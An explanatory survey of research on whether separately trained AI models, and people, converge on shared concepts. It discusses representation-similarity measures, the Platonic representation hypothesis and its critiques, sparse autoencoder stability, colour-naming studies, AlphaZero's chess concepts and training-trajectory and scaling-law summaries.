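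Most real networks include nonlinear steps, and Yang and colleagues proved that two common types never make the directions more parallel and generally make them less parallel. The proof assumes extremely wide networks and symmetrical data. They tested the prediction in Gemma 4, a language model, on 18 kinds of translation, such as English to Spanish. Removing one nonlinear step made the translation directions more parallel in all 18. With the step removed, a classifier trained on some of the word pairs also did at least as well on new pairs in 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

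## Do separately trained large models represent the same things?

Researchers don't know the right summary to look for in large models, so they test the models by comparing them with one another. If the universality claim is true, models with different designs and training should encode the same inputs in similar ways. Similarity wouldn't prove the claim, because models can resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world. It also wouldn't show that the shared representation is small.

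### How to compare two representations

Comparing the individual numbers inside two networks is pointless, because the 50th number in one has no particular connection to the 50th in the other. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Suppose two models each represent six things by a single number:

| | Dog | Cat | Wolf | Taxi | Bus | Car |
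|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

Model A puts the dog next to the cat (both are pets) and the taxi next to the bus (both are public transport). Model B groups things that look alike, so the dog is next to the wolf and the taxi is next to the car.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common:

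$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A. With $k=1$ the overlap is 0, because each item's nearest neighbour differs between the two models. With $k=2$ the overlap is 1, because in both models each animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals, and likewise for the vehicles.

Kernel alignment uses the sizes of the similarities as well. A kernel is a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs, usually the dot product of their representations. The most common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), first subtracts the average representation in each model and then compares the two tables $K$ and $L$:

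$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The example scores 0.97 out of 1 because the wide gap between animals and vehicles outweighs everything else. The same two models can therefore score 0, 0.97 or 1, depending on the measure.

A third method, stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable adapter. If the hybrid works well, the later layers can use the first network's representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment that successfully stitched together networks trained on two different collections of photographs. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Other researchers later connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could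 caption images. But because the adapter is trained, success shows only that a simple translation between the two representations exists, not that they were alike to begin with.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if some train only on images and others only on text. They compare images and text to different shadows of one world, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only by its shadows on a wall.

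Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and measured how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 neighbours in ten were the same, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The paper left open whether 0.16 reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

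"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained models converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. This preference for simplicity would rule out Wentworth's example of a system that performs perfectly while encrypting everything inside it, because needless encryption isn't simple.

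They also prove convergence in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. The ideal network of this kind has, apart from a constant,

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}$$

If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the dot product of their representations is log 8, or about 2.1. The probabilities are the same for images and descriptions, so the vision network and the language network end up with the same kernel.

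Real images and sentences don't match one to one. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and captions usually leave out most of the picture. Huh and colleagues therefore expect the information two inputs share to limit how similar the models can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the similarity scores.

The probabilities in the proof are also those of the training data. Weddings are far more common in photographs and writing than in daily life, and both networks would learn this exaggeration. The proof shows convergence on the statistics of the world only if the data sample the world fairly.

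### Better baselines and larger samples

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. First, when each representation contains thousands of numbers and there are only about a thousand inputs, accidental correlations add up, so even unrelated representations have a CKA well above zero. Second, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best score, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more layers to compare. Two 30-layer models allow 900 comparisons, while two ten-layer models allow 100.

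The remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that most images have the wrong one, and repeat the whole calculation many times, including the choice of layers. If only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed a threshold $\tau$, the corrected version of a score $s$ is

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

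But these two measures differ in two ways, since nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a global measure that ignores distances. The measure links all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of connections, then counts the links the two models share. In the six-item example, two of the five links match, cat to wolf and bus to car. Across the same 204 pairs, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap and also rose with model size.

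You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose relative lengths differed between the two models. In one version, a 1 percent difference cut a link's weight by almost two thirds, and the scores fell to about 6 percent of their original values. The lower weights were bound to reduce the scores somewhat, but larger models' tendency to score higher also weakened. Vision and language models therefore seem to converge on which things are related much more than on exactly how closely.

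All of these comparisons used the same 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In such a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing more similar is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

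With more candidates, the vision model might match a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbours, the overlap between images and text hardly depended on the collection's size. The real models, like the two in the table, agreed about broad groups but not about the closest match within a group.

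Short captions rarely mention a car's pose, so missing information could explain part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved until the captions were 100 to 250 words long, then levelled off. It reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent by a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of images. The contrast between coarse and fine is not perfectly consistent, however, since the ranking measure reached 77 to 85 percent within single categories of image.

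The tendency for more capable language models to be more similar to vision models also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many stronger than any in the 2024 study. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the strongest models were no more similar to vision models than the best models in the old trend were, and extending the old trend line predicted their similarity less accurately than guessing the average. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

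Agreement about broad groups is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, since the hypothesis implies that fine detail is lost. But almost any competent system would separate animals from vehicles, so this agreement is weak evidence that there is one right set of concepts.

### Translating from one model to another

Text embedding models turn a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate one model's lists into another's without having both models' lists for any passage. This is like aligning two unlabelled maps of a town by the pattern of the streets.

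Their system, vec2vec, translates through a common space. Its training rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from genuine lists, that return to the original list when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between passages. It received lists for a million passages from each model, and no passage was encoded by both.

The researchers tested each translation by comparing it with 8,192 genuine lists from the second model. When the two models had different base networks, the closest list was the correct one 82 to 100 percent of the time. Three of the models had the same kind of base network, BERT, and among these the correct list was almost always the closest even without translation, so a common starting point can make models more similar.

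The translator learned from Wikipedia-based questions and answers and also worked well on tweets. On medical records, it picked the correct list between 1 and 60 percent of the time for models with different base networks. For CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, the range was 0 to 72 percent. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Removing any main part of the method made it fail. The successes are strong evidence that text models arrange passages in similar shapes, but the failures could mean either that the shapes differ or that the search missed the match.

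In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) asked whether corresponding directions inside two models also have the same effects. For each word, they found the direction in a model's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They studied 45 models from 2025 or earlier, including 23 language models from five families.

For pairs of language models from different families, one study used 6,000 words to find the rotation that best matched one model's directions to the other's. It then rotated the first model's directions for 300 new words and added them to the second model's activity. Adding a word's direction should also affect related words, so pushing a model toward "dog" should make "puppy" more likely than "carburettor". In the later layers, the rotated directions' effects on 2,499 other words had a rank correlation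 of 0.72 with the effects of the second model's own directions. The best linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.78. A rotation preserves lengths and angles and did nearly as well, so the two models' directions have similar geometry as well as similar content.

Rotations also partly work between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model and added it to one half of a picture of two dogs inside Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. In 92 percent of tests like this, Qwen3-VL's answers placed the new object in that half only. Because Qwen3-VL was trained on images and text together, a cleaner test used 19 image classifiers that were not trained on text. The rotated directions raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold. In log-odds, the increase was only 23 percent of that from the classifier's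 own direction, and two thirds of the increase also applied to closely related classes.

These classifiers had still learned 1,000 categories that people chose. Vision models trained without labels did not align with language models in this test, although they do align by measures of ordinary activity. The shared effects may therefore depend on shared human categories. The modest transfer between text and images also fits the finding by You and colleagues that exact distances don't converge across the two.

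### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are a useful comparison because many learn from physical simulations instead of human writing and photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some received the three-dimensional positions of atoms, some text codes for molecules, and others proteins or ordinary language.

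Models that read text codes were noticeably similar to models that received atomic positions. The codes omit positions, but they list the atoms and bonds, which largely determine the shapes of the small molecules in the test. For proteins, models of the sequence and models of the folded structure were almost twice as similar as the best such pairs for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors were more similar to the most accurate model.

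Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated how many independent variables each representation used. They found about five for a collection of small molecules and about ten for more varied materials, with broadly similar counts across architectures. This is some of the best evidence that trained models share small summaries. But the count depends on how varied the collection is, so it isn't fixed for matter in general. Similar counts also don't show that the models use the same variables.

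### Do the models share features?

Rotating a representation changes none of its distances or dot products, so neighbour overlap and CKA can't tell us which directions correspond to concepts. To find such directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a large model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. A common type calculates

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z$$

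where $x$ is the model's activity at one point in a text. TopK keeps only the largest few entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W_e$, $W_d$ and $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. In a French court judgment, for example, the active features might include one for French and one for law.

If these features were the model's real concepts, repeating the procedure should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting point. Each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, but only 30 percent were shared. Paulo and Belrose found similar differences in three language models. One older type of autoencoder gave more stable features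 than the TopK type, so the result depends partly on the type of autoencoder used.

The length of the list also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that the lists are incomplete and that their entries aren't basic units. When they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, many features broke down into combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder. A feature for polar bears might split into bears, white things and the Arctic. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whatever size suits the task, which would make the features a task-specific abstraction rather than a natural one.

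A newer study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

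Even the unstable features reflected something repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which some true features filled a small space, such as a plane, instead of a single direction. Different runs found the same space but divided it differently, as one map might measure positions along north and east and another along northeast and northwest. Chan and colleagues described the same situation with speed and temperature, where minds use different blends of the same information. This result supports the weakest form of universality but gives no reason to expect a discrete list of concepts.

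Comparing features between different models is harder still. If two autoencoders find different features in the same model, then differences between two models' features may also come from the autoencoders. Training one autoencoder on several models at once gives them a shared list of features, but it may also create some of the agreement it is meant to detect, so the same list would have to reappear in separate runs.

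Some units do recur without this help. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study of "Rosetta neurons", single neurons that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. These neurons show that models share some concepts, but not that they share most of them. Similarly, the small networks that learned group operations used solutions from one family, but not always the same ones.

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that larger models necessarily have better representations. They hypothesise that ordinary training often produces representations that are fractured and entangled. In a fractured representation, knowledge that belongs together is split up, so a network might have one mechanism for adding prices and another for adding distances. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each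 other, so changing how the network adds prices might alter its spelling.

High similarity scores don't rule out fractured representations. The scores compare networks' activity and not how the networks produce it, so a network with two separate mechanisms for addition could score as similar to a network with one if both group inputs in much the same way. If fractured representations are common, a model may contain the information in a natural abstraction without having a single unit that corresponds to it.

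### A shared world or shared data?

The main alternative explanation is that models are similar because people build them in similar ways and train them on overlapping data. Many language models are transformers that learned from the same web pages, books and encyclopedias. Even models with no training examples in common usually learn from things that people chose to photograph, describe or label.

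Studies conflict on whether architecture alone makes models' representations similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the average similarity between language models, measured by CKA, was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found almost no similarity between untrained models, using a measure based on the displacements between representations.

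Both results can be right. An untrained network scrambles its input arbitrarily, but passages that share many words may still produce similar activity within each such network, which would raise CKA. Training could then replace this superficial similarity with a different kind. A high CKA between trained models is therefore poor evidence of shared knowledge unless it is compared with the CKA between untrained ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the choice of inputs also affects how similar two models look.

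The direct evidence on how training data affects representational similarity comes from smaller models. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied the proportion of training examples the two networks shared. In most of their experiments, pairs that shared more examples had more similar representations.

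They also varied the task while keeping the images the same. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. At one extreme, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the other, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour. The networks became more similar as their tasks overlapped more. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that shared tasks produce shared representations, and Harwood's view that concepts depend on goals.

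However, even the networks that shared no examples learned from two halves of one collection, with the same kinds of pictures and the same labels. Li and colleagues therefore measured the effect of sharing particular examples, but not the effect of sharing human habits of selection. That influence is hard to remove because any two data sets about the same world will have something in common, and according to the hypothesis, models learn this common part.

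An experiment with simulated worlds could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would create two worlds with different objects and laws of motion, then write two sets of rules for choosing and labelling scenes. They would train networks of several architectures on each combination of world and rules, with no scene used to train more than one network. They would then show all the networks the same new scenes and measure how similar their representations are, using untrained networks as a baseline.

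If the hypothesis is right, networks trained on data from the same world, but selected and labelled by different rules, should be more similar than networks trained on data from different worlds under the same rules. If selection and labelling matter more, the networks that share rules should be more similar. Both sets of rules would have to preserve each world's main regularities in the data, since a network can't learn a regularity that its data don't contain.

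The scientific models come closest to this experiment, because their data sets differ but describe matter that follows the same physics. On familiar materials, Edamadaka and colleagues found that models with different architectures but the same training data were more similar than models with the same architecture but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, the models grouped by architecture, and nearly all of them failed in the same way, producing similar representations that left out important information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models' training data are not yet varied enough for them to learn a universal representation. If they are right, the grouping by data set should fade as the training data become broader.

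## Do people and machines share concepts?

People may agree because they have similar brains and cultures, just as models may agree because they share data. The most useful comparisons remove one of these shared influences at a time.

### Learning a word from a few examples

Wentworth argues that children learn words from far too few examples to be choosing among all possible rules, which is also an argument for shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children do nearly all of the learning before they hear the word, by noticing patterns in unlabelled experience. When someone points and says "dog", the child only has to work out which of these patterns the word refers to.

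Wentworth and Lorell note that children see different dogs, yet come to mean much the same thing by the word "dog". They infer that its meaning must be something that can be learned from any large, typical sample of dogs. They take that meaning to be the natural latent of such samples, if one exists, but admit that this step is sketchy. They also leave open why people organise their thinking around summaries whose contents they mostly don't know, such as the 1.2 gigabytes of a typical dog genome.

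The list of candidate meanings for a word can also be longer than the speed of word learning suggests. Suppose each candidate fits one scene in 1,000, and different candidates fit unrelated scenes. One example then rules out 99.9 percent of the wrong candidates, so five examples could be enough to identify the right one among about a million billion. A list that long is still a tiny fraction of all possible rules.

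Psychologists disagree about how much a child learns from those few examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out that children of two or three can often infer roughly which things a word like "dog" covers. Carey (2011), in *Beyond Fast Mapping*, argues that the first few exposures give only a partial meaning, and that a long learning process follows. Even then, children would need to start with a shortlist of concepts, because a million examples would be far too few without one. But Carey also argues that children sometimes have to create new conceptual building blocks, as when they learn what number words mean, so those concepts can't have been on the list from the start.

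Children may narrow down the possible meanings of a new word partly by using words they already know. *The emergence of abstract ideas* (Colunga and Smith, 2003) proposes that children learn how words pick out categories by generalising from familiar words. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) built models that learn one such generalisation, the shape bias, which is the expectation that objects with the same name have the same shape. A child who has learned this bias from "ball", "cup" and "spoon" can guess that "fork" covers other things shaped like the first fork. If so, the meanings a child considers depend partly on the language, and therefore on the culture.

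Wentworth and Lorell tried a very simple version of the theory in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. They ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 irises. The group labels had about 1.57 bits of entropy, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. Once two observers agree on the groups, one labelled flower from each group is enough to teach the words. But both runs used the same program, flowers and measurements, so the test left out most ways two minds can differ.

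### Colour words

Speakers of unrelated languages have similar eyes and brains but different cultures, so comparing them helps to show how much concepts depend on culture. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes the largest such comparison, the World Color Survey, in which about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named the colours of 330 chips.

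Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues analysed these data along with American English in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018). They scored colour vocabularies with the information bottleneck, which trades compression against prediction. A speaker has a slightly blurred impression of a colour and chooses a word, and a listener tries to reconstruct the colour from the word. The vocabulary's complexity is the information the word carries about the speaker's impression, and its accuracy is the information the word carries about the colour. A language with a single word for all colours would score zero on both. A language with a separate word for each chip would be as accurate as possible, but its complexity could be as high as 8.4 bits. The method gives the best possible vocabulary for each trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

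Every language was close to the theoretical limit, with an average deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour words. The real vocabularies also resembled the calculated ones. The average distance between them was 0.18, where zero means identical, compared with 0.47 under the older theory. A single number, the weight given to accuracy, accounted for most of the variation between languages. *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (2018), by the same researchers, adds that efficient vocabularies, like real ones, have soft boundaries and often leave large regions of colour without a consistent name.

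Cultures therefore don't divide up colours arbitrarily. But the theory allows many good colour vocabularies, and it starts from human vision. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the differences between colours in CIELAB, a coordinate system designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. An animal with other light receptors would probably need other categories.

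Sometimes a set of categories is spread across a community, and no one speaker has all of it. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports this pattern among speakers of Hadzane, the language of a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. The average speaker named only 11.7 of 23 coloured tiles, and the average tile received about eight different names. No speaker had the complete set of categories, but 74 percent of the groups of tiles that a speaker gave the same name fell within a single colour category found across world languages. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a group of only one or two tiles is unlikely to cross a category boundary.

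Machines can help separate the influence of human biology on colour naming from other influences. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a game in which one network had to communicate a colour to another. The networks' vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but only when the networks had to use discrete symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming is a general property of communication with discrete words and doesn't depend on human biology.

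Language models are a less clean test because they have been trained on a great deal of text about colour. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the red, green and blue values of the 330 chips and asked for English colour names. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English usage, but many others, including some very large ones, used simpler naming systems. All the models did poorly when given CIELAB coordinates instead.

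Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether the better models were only imitating English by having four of them pass on invented vocabularies. Each chain began with made-up words such as "tovo" assigned to the chips at random. A model saw a sample of these assignments, with no mention of colour, and labelled all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. When people did this in an earlier experiment with 20 chains, their random vocabularies gradually came to resemble real ones. The models' vocabularies also came close to the efficiency limit after about four rounds. Only Gemini developed vocabularies with the full range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three models settled on simple ones.

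The models may have recognised the numbers as colours. In a further test, Gemini labelled circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It formed compact categories when it saw pictures, but had difficulty when it received only the two numbers for each circle. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that models learn from internet text what colour codes look like, but not what the numbers for the circles mean. So the models probably started with human information about which colours are similar. The colour experiment is good evidence that they then compress this information much as people do, but weak evidence that they would form the same colour categories without it.

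### How far do people agree?

Cultures also broadly agree on how to classify animals. In the 1990s, Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort their local mammals into groups. Both the villagers and the students produced family trees that broadly matched scientific classification, but they used the trees differently. The students thought that a disease found in two very different mammals was more likely to affect all mammals than one found in two similar species. The villagers tended to reason about how the animals lived and how a disease might spread between them. Two cultures can therefore share a summary but use it to answer different queries.

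Agreement on categories can also hide differences between individuals. Wentworth and Lorell take the fact that language works at all as evidence that people share concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues measured how far people share them. They asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person answered the same 36 questions twice about one animal or politician, and the two answers matched 88 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart.

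Marti and colleagues then grouped participants who gave similar answers, using a statistical model that allowed for inconsistency in individual answers. They counted each group as having a different version of the concept.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of each concept, from similarity | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Versions of each concept, from features | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people share a version | 14–70% | 13–33% |

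People were mostly unaware of these differences. They typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed on a typical judgement only 50 percent of the time, with averages for individual words as low as 33 percent. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement, because two random people answering a two-choice question agree about half the time if the population is evenly split, and more often if it isn't.

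The study is strong evidence against the idea that people have identical concepts, but weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still call the same birds penguins. Nearly everyone in the study agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but opinions differed on whether they are graceful. Vision and language models are also more alike in their broad groupings than in their fine distinctions.

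### Objects in models and brains

In the largest comparison of people's and models' concepts of objects, published in 2025, Changde Du and colleagues had a language model and a model that also accepts images pick the odd one out of three objects. They collected 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 everyday objects, then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices. The object left out should be the one that remains after pairing the two whose lists match best. Although the choices covered less than half a percent of the possible trios, 66 numbers per object were enough to predict other choices well. Most of the numbers had an obvious meaning, such as how strongly an object is associated with food or animals, and many matched the dimensions that researchers had found in people's choices. The numbers also partly matched activity in brain areas that respond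 to faces, bodies and places.

This is good evidence that models and people organise objects in similar ways, but the number 66 has no special significance. An earlier analysis of about 1.5 million human choices found 49 dimensions, and the number rose to 66 when researchers added more data. The models were also trained on what people write about these objects, so the agreement could come from human language.

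Vision networks that never learned from text avoid part of this problem. Also in 2025, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared many such networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The dimensions that the networks shared best matched the brain, and reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely lowered its similarity to the brain. The hypothesis predicts this, though brain scans are blurry and may mainly pick up broad distinctions. Florian Mahner and colleagues found a clearer difference between people and an image classifier when they gave the classifier the odd-one-out task. Its choices depended mostly on visual properties such as texture and shape, whereas people relied more on what the objects were.

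*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani and Soffer, 2025) reports that language models' categories have broadly the same boundaries as people's but also miss subtler differences in meaning. It found that the models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, by an information-theoretic measure. Smaller models that read a whole passage at once matched human categories better than much larger models that generate text.

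People are nearly optimal at naming colours but inefficient with other concepts, possibly because the query sets differ. The colour studies score a vocabulary only on how well a listener can reconstruct a colour. People use their concept of a bird to judge what it eats, whether it can fly and whether it would make a good pet, so details that look wasteful under one measure may be necessary for other queries.

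Evidence of agreement is much weaker for abstract and social concepts. Marti and colleagues found more versions of concepts of politicians than of animals, at least in their similarity experiment. In *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, a program identified the concept of causality from brain activity with an accuracy of 0.89 among English speakers and 0.80 among Mandarin speakers, but its accuracy fell to 0.62 when it had to generalise from one language to the other. Mandarin speakers also thought of "equality" more in its mathematical sense, and English speakers more in its social sense. The samples were small, so these differences may not be typical of the two languages. They are plausible, though, because people learn such concepts largely from one another and can't check them against a physical object.

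### Learning concepts from a chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It saw no human games or writing, so any concepts it shares with human players can't come from shared data. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether weighted sums of its internal activity could reproduce human concepts, using about 100,000 positions and many stages of training. The sums recovered many of these concepts, including threats, the value of the pieces and whether a player could deliver checkmate on the next move. Most of them emerged during training.

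The AlphaZero result is some of the cleanest evidence that different minds can arrive at the same concepts independently. But AlphaZero and human players share the exact rules and single goal of chess, so the result is consistent with Harwood's view that minds need similar goals to have similar concepts.

Lisa Schut and colleagues later tried the opposite, teaching people concepts that came from AlphaZero. They searched its activity for directions associated with choosing one plan over a worse one. They kept those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

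This improvement supports the claim that people can learn unfamiliar abstractions once they become relevant, but the experiment had only four participants and no comparison group that studied other puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from chance or general practice. Schut and colleagues had also discarded any concept that the second network couldn't learn. Their results suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but provide no estimate of how many they can't learn.

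## Can a large model itself be described by a few numbers?

A large neural network is also a complex system, with as many as trillions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the natural abstraction hypothesis applies to networks as it does to gases, a few numbers should answer most questions about a network's behaviour. This claim is separate from the one about shared features because it concerns only what a network does, not how it represents things.

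### Similar paths through training

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained 2,296 networks to classify small photographs into ten categories. They varied the architecture, size, training method and random starting point, and saved each network about 70 times during training, for a total of 151,407 snapshots. They described each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to the categories for all 50,000 training images, which takes 450,000 numbers (nine per image, since the tenth probability follows from the others).

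To compare two snapshots, they used the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$d(P,Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)}$$

Here $p_n(c)$ and $q_n(c)$ are the probabilities that the two snapshots give to category $c$ for image $n$. An image adds nothing to the sum if both snapshots give it the same probabilities. If one snapshot gives 90 percent to "cat" and 10 percent to "dog", while the other gives 50 percent to each, the image adds 0.11.

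Mao and colleagues then looked for a map with few dimensions that preserved these distances. On a scale where 100 percent means the distances are preserved perfectly, a three-dimensional map scored 76 percent and a 50-dimensional map scored 98 percent. For ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a three-dimensional map scored 84 percent. As in the sloppy models from physics, a few directions mattered far more than the rest.

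Some of this was bound to happen, because nearly all the networks' paths start with about the same probability for every category and end with the right answers on the training images. But the networks could have taken many routes between those ends, and they didn't take the shortest one. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual route, and larger networks followed much the same route as smaller ones of similar design, only faster. On 10,000 new images, where the networks' final answers differed more, three dimensions still reached 63 percent. Architecture mattered most on those images, where networks of the same design tended to make the same mistakes, whatever their training method.

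*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the number of dimensions stays small because of the task, not because the networks lack flexibility. The argument relies on linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. If it is right, results on ten categories of photograph are little guide to how many dimensions a model trained on most of the internet would need.

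The distance is also an average over images, so rare disagreements hardly affect it. Suppose two networks agree on every image but one, where the first is 99 percent sure of the right answer and the second is 99 percent sure of a wrong one. The distance between them is 0.00003. Equally advanced networks in the same broad group of architectures were typically about 0.1 apart, or 3,000 times as far.

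### Loss and compute

For language models, the best-known small summary is a scaling law. It predicts a model's loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give two common forms:

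$$L(C) = \frac{c}{C^{\gamma}} + h, \qquad L(N,D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

$C$ is the number of calculations used in training, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of words and word fragments in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate by training models of several sizes. The constants $h$ and $e$ are the loss that would remain however large the model became. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11 percent of the loss above $h$. For transformers, $C$ is roughly $6ND$, so training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion words and fragments takes about $6\times10^{22}$ calculations.

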